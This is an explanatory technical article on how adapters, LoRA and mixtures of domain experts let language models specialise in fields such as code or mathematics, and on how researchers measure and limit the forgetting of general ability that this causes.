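# Domain adapters and mixtures of domain experts in language models: specialising without losing general ability

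## What adapters, domain experts and forgetting are

Training on a very large and mixed collection of text makes a language model fairly good at many things. Organisations often want it to be better in one field, such as law, medicine or programming, so they usually train it further on material from that field. This improves the model in that field but tends to make it worse at other things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting.

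Adapters and domain experts are two ways of limiting the damage. In both, the developer starts from a base model and freezes all or most of its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), so that further training cannot change them. The new learning goes into added parts. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights attached to the frozen model. An expert is one of several parallel layers, or sometimes adapters, in the same place in a model, and a component called a router decides which of them process a given input. Full fine-tuning, the alternative, can change every weight in the base model.

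Chronopoulou, Peters and Dodge (2021) note in *Efficient Hierarchical Domain Adaptation for Pretrained Language Models* that "domain" has no generally accepted definition, and Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) say in *DEMIX Layers* that its definition is debated. Both papers use a text's source as a proxy for its domain. A workable definition is a body of text or tasks with its own content and style. In practice, researchers separate domains by source (court opinions, one website) or by skill (mathematics, code). Domains overlap either way, since a web page about mathematics is mostly English prose.

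### The transformer block and the stages of training

Almost all current language models are transformers. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks with the same layout. Each block has two main parts, an attention layer and a feedforward layer (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019, *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*). The attention layer moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect that "river" came earlier. The feedforward layer then processes each token separately, using the same weights for all of them. The block adds each layer's output to that layer's input, so each layer only adjusts the vectors it receives. Extra parts are easy to attach because they only have to add a further adjustment.

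Most of the weights are in the feedforward layers. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives the dimensions of a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The 32-billion-weight model has 64 blocks, vectors of 5,120 numbers and feedforward layers with an inner width of 26,624. From these dimensions, the feedforward layers contain about 26 billion weights, or 81% of the total outside the vocabulary tables. This helps explain why people who build experts usually copy the feedforward layer and share everything else between the experts.

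Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum, over all positions t, of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the log of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. It then went through about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training, which kept the same objective but used more carefully chosen data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition, and defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general data. A closely related practice, continued pretraining, takes a finished base model and trains it further on next-token prediction with domain text.

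Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of instructions and good responses, and the model learns to predict the response given the instruction. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, a checker or a learned scoring model rates them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The order of these stages varies. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 16 billion weights that went through supervised fine-tuning first, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialised versions of its largest model, merged their weights, and did supervised fine-tuning last. Domain training can enter at any of these stages, so two studies of "domain adaptation" may differ a thousandfold in how much data they use.

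### Why training on one domain damages others

An ordinary transformer uses the same weights for every domain. Each feedforward matrix processes contracts, recipes and Python, so a change to it that helps with one also alters the output for the others.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, put this in terms of gradients. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and training moves the weights a small step η in the opposite direction. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new material and g_old the gradient of the loss on material the model has already mastered. After one small step on the new material, the loss on the old material changes by approximately

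ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way, in which case the old loss falls too, and negative when they point in opposite directions, in which case the old loss rises.

To test this, Yang and colleagues gave models several multiple-choice question sets, trained each model on the questions it had got wrong, and rechecked the ones it had got right. Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, learned 127 questions from MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of subjects, but forgot 193 it had previously answered correctly. As the formula predicts, among old questions with opposed gradients, the model forgot 36% of the most strongly opposed third and 0.9% of the least opposed third.

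They also split the product weight by weight and found that typically 50 to 75% of weights pushed the old loss up. For Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, the split was almost even, at 50.4 to 49.6. The net effect was harmful because the conflicting weights made larger contributions, totalling −1,242 against +710 from the helpful ones. The formula describes only one small step, while a training run takes thousands, and the gradients shift along the way. The researchers also saw similar forgetting with LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, so moving the updates into a small module does not by itself remove the conflict.

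Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found a different route to damage, through words that the new data lacks. At every position, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. A token that never occurs in the new corpus therefore only ever gets pushed down. The individual pushes are tiny, but Adam, the standard training algorithm, rescales small and consistent gradients into full-sized steps. The authors trained six models on Korean text while holding fixed the output weights most exposed to this drift. In five of the six, that removed between 31% and 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. (The sixth had collapsed altogether at its chosen learning rate.)

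### How researchers measure forgetting

A model shows forgetting when, after training on a new domain, it scores lower on material outside that domain that it could handle before. Measuring this requires running the same tests before and after training. A low score after training is not evidence of forgetting by itself, because the base model may have scored just as low.

One common measure is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts text:

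perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where T is the number of tokens. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The expression inside the exponential is the loss, so a rise in loss translates directly into a factor on perplexity. Han and colleagues define forgetting as the mean rise in loss over a set of old domains. For a model with 1.4 billion weights from the open Pythia series, they measured rises of 0.056 after training on mathematics, 0.083 after code and 0.512 after Korean. As factors on perplexity these are increases of 6%, 9% and 67%. Each run leaves its own new domain out of the test pool, so the three figures are not strictly comparable, but the order was the same in all three models that the authors compared.

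Perplexity takes little compute to measure and picks up small changes, but it gives little idea of whether the model can still answer a question. Researchers test that with benchmark accuracy, the share of test items that a model gets right. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) averages accuracy on three benchmarks of everyday reasoning and school science, and finds that LoRA mostly forgets less than full fine-tuning on that measure.

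Average accuracy can hide forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore sort questions into those a model answers correctly both times, wrongly both times, only before training (lost), or only after it (gained). Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after domain training. It may still have lost 80 answers and gained 80 others, and learning one fact does not make up for losing another. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. If each question has four options, 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky right ones, and the paper's correction expects 30% of these to turn wrong the second time. That accounts for 30 of the 80 losses and leaves 50 as forgetting. After this correction, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting from continued pretraining on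 code and mathematics, with larger models forgetting less. They add that a lost answer may still be in the model. One code-trained model followed its answers to plain factual questions with program code, which made the answers hard to extract.

The choice of tests matters at least as much as the arithmetic. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on a mixture of half legal and half general material. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.4%, but its score on a set of multilingual tests fell by 16.4%. Anyone who had checked only MMLU-Pro would have reported no forgetting. Thede and colleagues want the term to cover any harmful drift in behaviour, including changes in verbosity and formatting. That is reasonable for someone about to deploy a model, but most studies of adapters and experts report perplexity or accuracy on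 a short list of benchmarks, so their claims of "no forgetting" apply only to those benchmarks.

### Two kinds of adapter

Houlsby and colleagues introduced the bottleneck adapter for transformers in 2019. It takes the vector h that comes out of a layer, squeezes it into a much shorter vector, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, expands the result to the original length and adds it to h:

h′ = h + W_up σ(W_down h)

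For vectors of length d and a bottleneck of width m, the adapter has 2md + d + m weights, including the constant terms. With d = 4,096 and m = 64, the adapter has about 528,000 weights. These start near zero, so at first the adapter passes h through almost unchanged and the model behaves like the base model. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in each block of BERT, an early transformer from Google. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the adapters scored 80.0 on average against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, and they trained 3.6% as many weights per task.

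LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, works on a single weight matrix and has no nonlinear step. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze a matrix W and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) AB

If W has d rows and k columns, A is d by r and B is r by k. (Hu and colleagues swap the letters and write the product as BA.) The rank r caps the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the layer's output. The constant α sets the strength of the change. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing by r keeps that strength roughly the same when the rank changes. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so here too training begins from the exact behaviour of the base model.

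A common matrix size in models with seven billion weights is 4,096 by 4,096. Full fine-tuning may change all 16,777,216 entries. LoRA at rank 16 trains 4,096 × 16 entries in A and 16 × 4,096 in B, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% as many.

Because LoRA only adds a matrix to W, the developer can compute the sum W′ once and store it in place of W. The adapted model then runs as fast as the original. A bottleneck adapter has a nonlinear step in the middle, so it must remain a separate operation. Hu and colleagues found that such adapters slowed GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, by 21 to 30% when it processed one short text at a time.

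### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts replaces the single feedforward layer of a block with several, E₁ to Eₙ, and adds a router. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, established the form in which only a few experts run for each token. In the version that Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give for current models, the router computes a score for every expert from the token's vector x, a softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers p₁ to pₙ that sum to one, and the layer keeps only the k largest:

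y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest pᵢ

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax gives them weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer runs the two top-scoring experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds the results. Shazeer and colleagues apply the softmax after discarding the lower scores, which would make the weights 0.73 and 0.27. Many models also have a shared expert that runs on every token. The largest K2-Horizon model has 192 routed experts in most of its blocks. Each token uses eight of them plus one shared expert, so only about 24 billion of the model's 376 billion weights are active per token.

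In most mixtures, the experts are not specialists in subjects such as law or chemistry, despite their name. A standard router chooses experts separately for each token, and training includes a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. Wang and colleagues observe that the resulting experts specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats on a newer model a test that others had run on Mixtral, an earlier mixture. It finds that most experts receive text from each source about as often as it occurs in the corpus, or less often. Domain does have some effect within the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares only tokens that occur in every domain and finds that the same token activates different neurons inside the experts depending on the domain, though the comparison uses just 6 to 11 distinct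 tokens.

Experts can specialise by domain when routing depends on the whole document. Gururangan and colleagues assign every token of a training document to one expert according to the document's label, so each expert trains on only one domain. Wang and colleagues' method needs no labels. Their router averages its scores over a whole document to pick a pool of experts (32 out of 128, say), then sends each token to eight experts from that pool. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, their model lost about 1 percentage point on exam questions in that subject, while a standard mixture trained on the same data lost about 10. By default, token-by-token routing does not produce domain experts that someone can add, remove or replace individually, so training has to constrain the routing in some way.

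### Recoverability and retention

The claim that a modular method "does not forget" can mean two things. The first is recoverability, which means the developer can restore the original model exactly by switching off the added parts. The second is retention, which means the model still scores as well as before on general tests with the added parts switched on.

An adapter can make a model worse on general text even though the original weights stay frozen. Suppose a frozen layer takes a single number and doubles it, but good predictions on legal text require tripling it. An adapter trained on legal text learns to add the input one more time. If the model then processes a recipe and the layer's input is 4, the layer and adapter together output 12 instead of the 8 that later layers were trained to work with. Removing the adapter restores the 8, because the frozen weight hasn't changed.

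Freezing the base model's weights guarantees that it can be recovered, provided the developer keeps track of any other changes. Houlsby and colleagues also retrain each block's normalisation weights for every task, so recovering the base model means restoring those too. If LoRA's matrix product has been merged into W, the developer must subtract it or have kept a copy of W.

Adapters can make a model much worse on text outside their domain, even when the model's original weights are frozen. Chronopoulou and colleagues froze GPT-2 and trained adapters on individual websites. On text from a biomedical site that none of the adapters had seen, plain GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.5. Switching on the adapters for a journal publisher lowered perplexity to 17.6, while switching on those for the hotel site booking.com raised it to 34.8.

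In *Brainstacks*, Abu Ayyash (2026) trained sets of adapters for chat, code, mathematics and other domains one after another, freezing each set when it was done. With all the sets active, losses were elevated across the domains and the quality of the generated text broke down. With only the chat adapters active, the loss on chat text was the same as when those adapters were trained. Abu Ayyash calls this an accumulation of outputs rather than forgetting, because every set is intact. On a before-and-after definition, it is forgetting for anyone who runs the model with all the sets active, and Abu Ayyash in effect accepts this by adding a router that activates only the relevant sets.

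Houlsby and colleagues write that their frozen model has "perfect memory of previous tasks", but they assume that each task runs with its own adapter. *I2I* (2023) states explicitly that separate adapters cause no forgetting when the task is known and the matching adapter is loaded. A person typing a question into a chat window doesn't label the task, so the system has to infer it.

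## LoRA against full fine-tuning on code and mathematics

Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model, but the model can still lose general ability while the adapter is in use. In the best-known test of this loss, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained the same base model many times on code or mathematics, sometimes with LoRA and sometimes with full fine-tuning, and measured what it learned and what it forgot. Later studies have reached partly different results, mostly because they used different training settings.

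### How the experiment worked

Biderman and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. In one set of runs they continued its pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages about mathematics. In another they did instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. The instruction sets were far smaller, with 73 million tokens of programming exercises and 103 million tokens of mathematics problems. The longest runs went through them 16 times. (Each pass through the data is an epoch.)

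The LoRA adapters covered all the attention and feedforward matrices, at ranks of 16, 64 and 256. The learning rate (the step size η in the gradient formula) was tuned separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. In a two-epoch trial on the instruction data, LoRA worked best at rates 10 to 20 times higher than full fine-tuning did, so a shared rate would have put one method at a disadvantage.

The test for code was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems scored by the share of attempts that passed the problem's tests. The test for mathematics was 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K. Forgetting was measured by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, in WinoGrande it works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge it answers school science questions. Random guessing would give an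 average of about 0.33.

The table shows the best code or mathematics score that full fine-tuning and rank-256 LoRA each reached, followed by their averages on the three general tests at the end of the longest run.

| Training | Best domain score, full | Best domain score, LoRA | Final general score, full | Final general score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
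| Code, instruction tuning | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.517 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

### What the models learned and forgot

In continued pretraining, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA. On code, it scored 0.218 on HumanEval after 4 billion tokens, about the same as rank-256 LoRA after 20 billion. HumanEval is so small that the final gap was only about six problems, but full fine-tuning was ahead at every training length. The gap was wider on mathematics.

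In instruction tuning, a high rank closed most of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. After four epochs of programming exercises, LoRA scored 0.358 at rank 16, 0.417 at rank 64 and 0.498 at rank 256. Full fine-tuning scored 0.470 after four epochs and peaked at 0.497 after eight. When Biderman and colleagues sampled more varied answers from the models, the fully fine-tuned model was ahead again on single attempts. On mathematics, LoRA came close to full fine-tuning at rank 64, with 0.624. They suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to the model's original training text than code is, so the adapter has less to change.

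Full fine-tuning on code caused the most forgetting. After 16 epochs of programming exercises, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 on the general tests, compared with 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64. The LoRA models scored about 0.65 after one epoch. If the base model started near that level, full fine-tuning erased almost three quarters of its margin over random guessing. On mathematics, the two methods caused nearly the same amount of forgetting once LoRA's rank reached 256. The mathematics web pages caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, probably because they consist overwhelmingly of ordinary English sentences, so the model kept training on skills that the general tests measure.

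Choosing a lower LoRA rank preserves more general ability, but the model learns less of the new skill. After 20 billion tokens of code, the general score was 0.635 at rank 16, 0.626 at rank 64, 0.617 at rank 256 and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. The corresponding HumanEval scores were 0.162, 0.196, 0.224 and 0.263.

Forgetting does not always increase with rank. After 16 epochs of programming exercises, rank 64 had forgotten slightly more than rank 256. But Biderman and colleagues had halved the learning rate for rank 256 because training became unstable at the higher rate, so rank was not the only difference between the two models. Developers can also limit forgetting by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still lost a substantial part of its performance on the original domain. The penalty reduced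 that loss, but the model then learned less, or more slowly.

### Does LoRA forget less for the same amount of learning?

A low forgetting score may only mean that the model learned little, since a model that barely changes has little chance to forget. Biderman and colleagues therefore measured learning and forgetting together by drawing trade-off curves. Each trained model is a point on a graph, with its score on the new domain on the vertical axis and its general score on the horizontal axis. Joining the points for one method gives its curve. As training continues, a model usually moves up as it learns and left as it forgets. If LoRA's curve lies to the right of the curve for full fine-tuning, LoRA keeps more general ability at the same level of new skill. If both methods lie on the same curve, LoRA has only moved less far along it, and a developer could get the same result by stopping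 full fine-tuning earlier.

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA preserves general ability better than full fine-tuning, but the final scores exaggerate the difference. After 20 billion tokens, the LoRA model scores 0.072 higher on the general tests, but the fully fine-tuned model has also learned more code. It is fairer to compare rank-256 LoRA with the full fine-tuning run that stopped at 4 billion tokens, because their HumanEval scores are similar (0.224 for LoRA and 0.218 for full fine-tuning). Their general scores are 0.617 and 0.599, a gap of only 0.018, so about three quarters of LoRA's apparent advantage came from having learned less. LoRA also needed five times as much training data as that full fine-tuning run.

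The result for code instruction tuning is much stronger. Rank-256 LoRA reached a HumanEval score of 0.498 after four epochs, with a general score of 0.631. Full fine-tuning needed eight epochs to reach nearly the same HumanEval score, 0.497, and by then its general score was 0.446, which is 0.185 below LoRA's.

Full fine-tuning mostly does better than LoRA on mathematics. In continued pretraining, LoRA's best GSM8K score was 0.203, with a general score of 0.620. Full fine-tuning scored higher on both after 4 billion tokens, with 0.224 and 0.629. The two methods were closer in instruction tuning. After two epochs, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.641 on GSM8K and 0.599 on the general tests. Rank-256 LoRA had the same general score after four epochs but only 0.625 on GSM8K. At a lower GSM8K score of about 0.605, LoRA had a slightly better general score than full fine-tuning, 0.607 against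 0.598. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, but warned that the pattern varied between datasets.

A method that forgets less may still produce a worse model overall. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over a sequence of tasks, using encoders, which are transformers that classify text rather than write it. LoRA forgot less, but full fine-tuning learned enough more to finish with a higher average accuracy across the tasks, 64.5% against 59.5%.

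### How LoRA restrains the model

Biderman and colleagues tested whether two existing techniques for constraining a model during training, weight decay and attention dropout, would limit forgetting as LoRA does. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Attention dropout randomly switches off parts of the attention computation so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one. The researchers tried two strengths of each on the programming exercises. With either technique, the model learned and forgot about as much as it did under plain full fine-tuning. With rank-256 LoRA, it learned as much and forgot less.

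LoRA also kept the model's answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. The researchers collected 50 answers to each HumanEval problem and counted the distinct ones. Full fine-tuning produced fewer than the base model, and LoRA fell in between. The count is crude, since two programs that differ by one space count as different, but it suggests that LoRA keeps the model closer to its original behaviour in more ways than the general tests measure.

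To find out what LoRA prevents, the researchers examined the update from full fine-tuning, which is the weights after training minus the weights before. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. The researchers counted how many pieces they needed to account for 90% of the update's total squared size. They needed over 1,500 for one attention matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Across the model, the count was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. It was already that high after 250 million tokens of code, and it rose with further training.

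This fits with LoRA's weaker learning in continued pretraining, but it doesn't show that learning to program requires a high-rank update. Full fine-tuning doesn't constrain its updates to be low-rank, and many small changes that do nothing useful would also raise the measured rank. Biderman and colleagues point out that adding faint random noise to a matrix gives a similar spread of singular values. They also analysed only continued pretraining on code. In instruction tuning, where LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, the useful part of the update may well have a much lower rank.

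### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

A year later, in *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and others at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab worked out when LoRA can match full fine-tuning. They trained newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families at ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for each setup. For supervised training, they measured loss instead of benchmark scores because it gives smoother results. They found that LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples if it meets two conditions.

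One condition is that adapters cover all the layers, especially the feedforward layers, which hold most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters with about 0.25 billion weights each and found that those on the attention layers did worse than those on the feedforward layers. Biderman and colleagues had seen the same pattern on code.

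The other condition is that the adapter has enough capacity for the information in the data. Thinking Machines Lab gives a way to estimate this. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and a typical training text contains about 1 bit per token that the model can't already predict. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion weights, so it can hold about 1.4 billion bits. Llama-2-7B is of similar size, so the estimate can also be applied to the 2024 experiment. The 20 billion tokens of code contain about 20 billion bits, or 14 times what the adapter can hold. The programming exercises contain about 73 million bits, which fit easily. LoRA fell behind on the large set and kept up on the small one, as the estimate implies.

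The estimate is only a rough guide. It counts the bits needed to memorise the data word for word, and learning a general skill should take fewer. But a rank-16 adapter can hold about 88 million bits, which should be just enough for the programming exercises, yet rank 16 was well behind in the 2024 results. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that it can't yet accurately predict when an adapter will run out of capacity.

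Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. In the common form that the company tested, the model writes a long answer and receives only a right-or-wrong signal, which carries about one bit. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights. In these experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

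Learning rate and batch size affect any comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines Lab confirmed this ratio on 14 models. In some settings, large batches (many examples per weight update) also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

LoRA also saves some computation. For an N × N weight matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token, with N² to compute the output and 2N² to compute the gradients. LoRA skips the N² multiplications for the frozen matrix's gradient and adds 6NR for an adapter of rank R. With N = 4,096 and R = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. However, Biderman and colleagues found that standard LoRA software tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch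 size.

Thinking Machines Lab measured only learning, so its results don't show whether LoRA still forgets less when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. The 2024 results give some reason to doubt that it does, because the high ranks that let LoRA catch up on code also made it forget more.

### Do improved versions of LoRA do better?

Researchers have proposed dozens of LoRA variants to close the gap in learning with full fine-tuning. He and colleagues tested 20 of them in 2026, in more than 3,000 experiments. On mathematics, they trained Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8 and tried eight learning rates for each method. At the lowest rate, plain LoRA scored 52.8% on GSM8K and a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1%. LoRA-GA sets the adapter's starting values from the model's gradients, which speeds up early training. At each method's best rate, plain LoRA reached 75.51% and the best variant reached 75.59%.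 On code, only two variants beat plain LoRA, both slightly. He and colleagues used a single random seed, so they can't say whether such small differences are real, but the effect of the learning rate is too large to be noise. They conclude that earlier papers, which often fixed one learning rate for all methods, probably underrated plain LoRA.

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, also measured forgetting, which they defined as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code with six kinds of adapter, tuned the learning rate for each, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Plain LoRA forgot least in four of the six mathematics settings and with both models on code.

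The clearest contrast was with PiSSA, a variant that trains the largest rank-1 pieces of the original weight matrix. After training on code, Llama's loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.011 with LoRA and by 0.043 with PiSSA, which correspond to perplexity increases of about 1% and 4%. PiSSA scored higher on one of the two code tests (40.5% against 37.0%) and slightly lower on the other. Li and colleagues also restored the largest pieces of the trained weight matrices to their original state. For all six methods, this reversed more forgetting than restoring the medium or small pieces, but on Llama it also lowered LoRA's mathematics accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The study has no full fine-tuning runs, so it ranks adapters against each other but does not test the 2024 experiment's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning.

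### What happens when full fine-tuning is gentler

Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the best scores on the new domain. That makes sense for someone who wants the strongest model for code or mathematics, but other rates would preserve more general ability. A sign of this problem appears in one of their side experiments, in which they trained Llama-2-7B on a broad mixture of conversations, mathematics, code and other tasks. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had the highest general score of any method, at 0.660, and LoRA was at about 0.65, so a comparison made then would have suggested that full fine-tuning forgets less. By the sixth epoch, full fine-tuning had dropped to 0.621, the lowest score of any method.

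Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) followed this up in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, using the same base model and mathematics problems. They tested each method at many learning rates and at several points during training, then compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. Full fine-tuning achieved better trade-offs than LoRA, provided that it used AdamW, the training algorithm that Meta had used to pretrain the model. When they compared the methods only at the learning rate that gave each its best mathematics score, they reproduced the 2024 result, with LoRA learning less and forgetting less. The two findings can both be true because full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less, and in this test it learned more mathematics than LoRA for the same amount of forgetting.

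They also offer an approximation that helps explain why a low rank is no guarantee of retention. If ΔW is the update to a layer and x is a vector that general text feeds into that layer, the layer's contribution to forgetting is roughly proportional to

½ E‖ΔW x‖²

where E‖ΔW x‖² is the squared length of the change in the layer's output, averaged over general text. Suppose general text always produces x = (3, 0). A rank-1 update that adds the first number to the output and ignores the second changes the output by (3, 0), which gives 4.5. A full-rank update that adds a tenth of both numbers changes it by (0.3, 0), which gives 0.045. The low-rank update does a hundred times more damage because it is larger in a direction that general text uses. In tests on GPT-2, Liu and colleagues found that higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs, once they allowed the learning rate to vary. This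 changes how to read the 2024 finding on rank. Lowering the rank does reduce forgetting at a given learning rate, but lowering the learning rate may do it at a smaller cost in new skill.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of newer models shows the same sensitivity. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools and compared two settings. The one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a collection of general tests. The paper compares supervised fine-tuning with a method that trains the model partly on its own answers, not with LoRA. Still, researchers who had tried only the more aggressive setting would have blamed full fine-tuning for largely avoidable forgetting. Joshi and colleagues propose choosing the setting with the highest sum of the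 gain on the new task and the change in the general score, or the one that learns the new task best within a set limit on forgetting.

LoRA's advantage in code instruction tuning, its largest in the 2024 experiment, has held up better than its advantage in general. Liu and colleagues' test at seven billion weights used mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off. Liu and colleagues tested code only on the smallest GPT-2, which has about 124 million weights. It is still unclear whether gentler full fine-tuning could close a gap of 0.185 on the general tests.

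Current models may also behave differently from Llama-2-7B because their developers pretrain them on far more text. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), longer pretraining makes a model forget more during later fine-tuning. The size of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to the gap today. In some settings, researchers have found that LoRA forgets at least as much as full fine-tuning.

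## When a low-rank adapter forgets as much as full fine-tuning, or more

Yang and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice experiment with LoRA on Qwen2.5 1.5B and found that LoRA did not reduce forgetting. Across four question sets, the model learned 549 questions and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with LoRA.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA often gives the adapted weight matrices strong new directions unlike any of the original ones, and that shrinking these directions reverses part of the forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) instead tie forgetting to how far the model's outputs move, regardless of which weights produce the change.

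### Singular vectors and intruder dimensions

The rank-1 pieces from a singular value decomposition of a weight matrix W act on an input x as follows:

W x = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ

Each piece takes the length of the input along one direction, vᵢ, multiplies it by a number, σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along another direction, uᵢ. The directions are called singular vectors, and the numbers are called singular values. If σᵢ is 5 and the input extends 2 units along vᵢ, the piece adds 10 units along uᵢ. Pieces with large singular values usually affect the output most.

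Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed each matrix before and after fine-tuning and compared the output directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a direction yⱼ of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are all the output directions of the original matrix and ε is a threshold, such as 0.5. They mostly checked the ten strongest directions in each tuned matrix.

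An intruder can still be a mixture of original directions. A vector that combines five of them equally has a cosine of only 0.45 with each, so it counts as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. *VeFA* (2025) objects that the cosine between singular vectors can drop without any loss of knowledge, and proposes defining intruders by the space that the original directions span.

The researchers trained RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, on six classification tasks. They also examined the Llama-2-7B models from the 2024 experiment on code and mathematics, and several public instruction-tuned versions of the older Llama-7B. Intruders appeared in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their ten strongest directions, and neither did a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. For the models trained on programming exercises,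 this difference mostly disappeared when the researchers looked beyond the top ten.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain the difference by how concentrated the update is. A new direction becomes an intruder only if it is strong enough to stand out from the original matrix. For LoRA, they expect this when

(α/r) σ₁(AB) > θ

where σ₁(AB) is the largest singular value of the adapter's matrix product and θ is a threshold that they calculate for each layer from the original weights. Across 18 adapters, their formula predicted the strength at which intruders appeared to within a factor of two in 82% of layers. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the median threshold of each adapter, known only after measurement, does equally well. The formula was also good at telling layers apart. Given one layer with intruders and one without, it ranked them correctly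 89% of the time on average.

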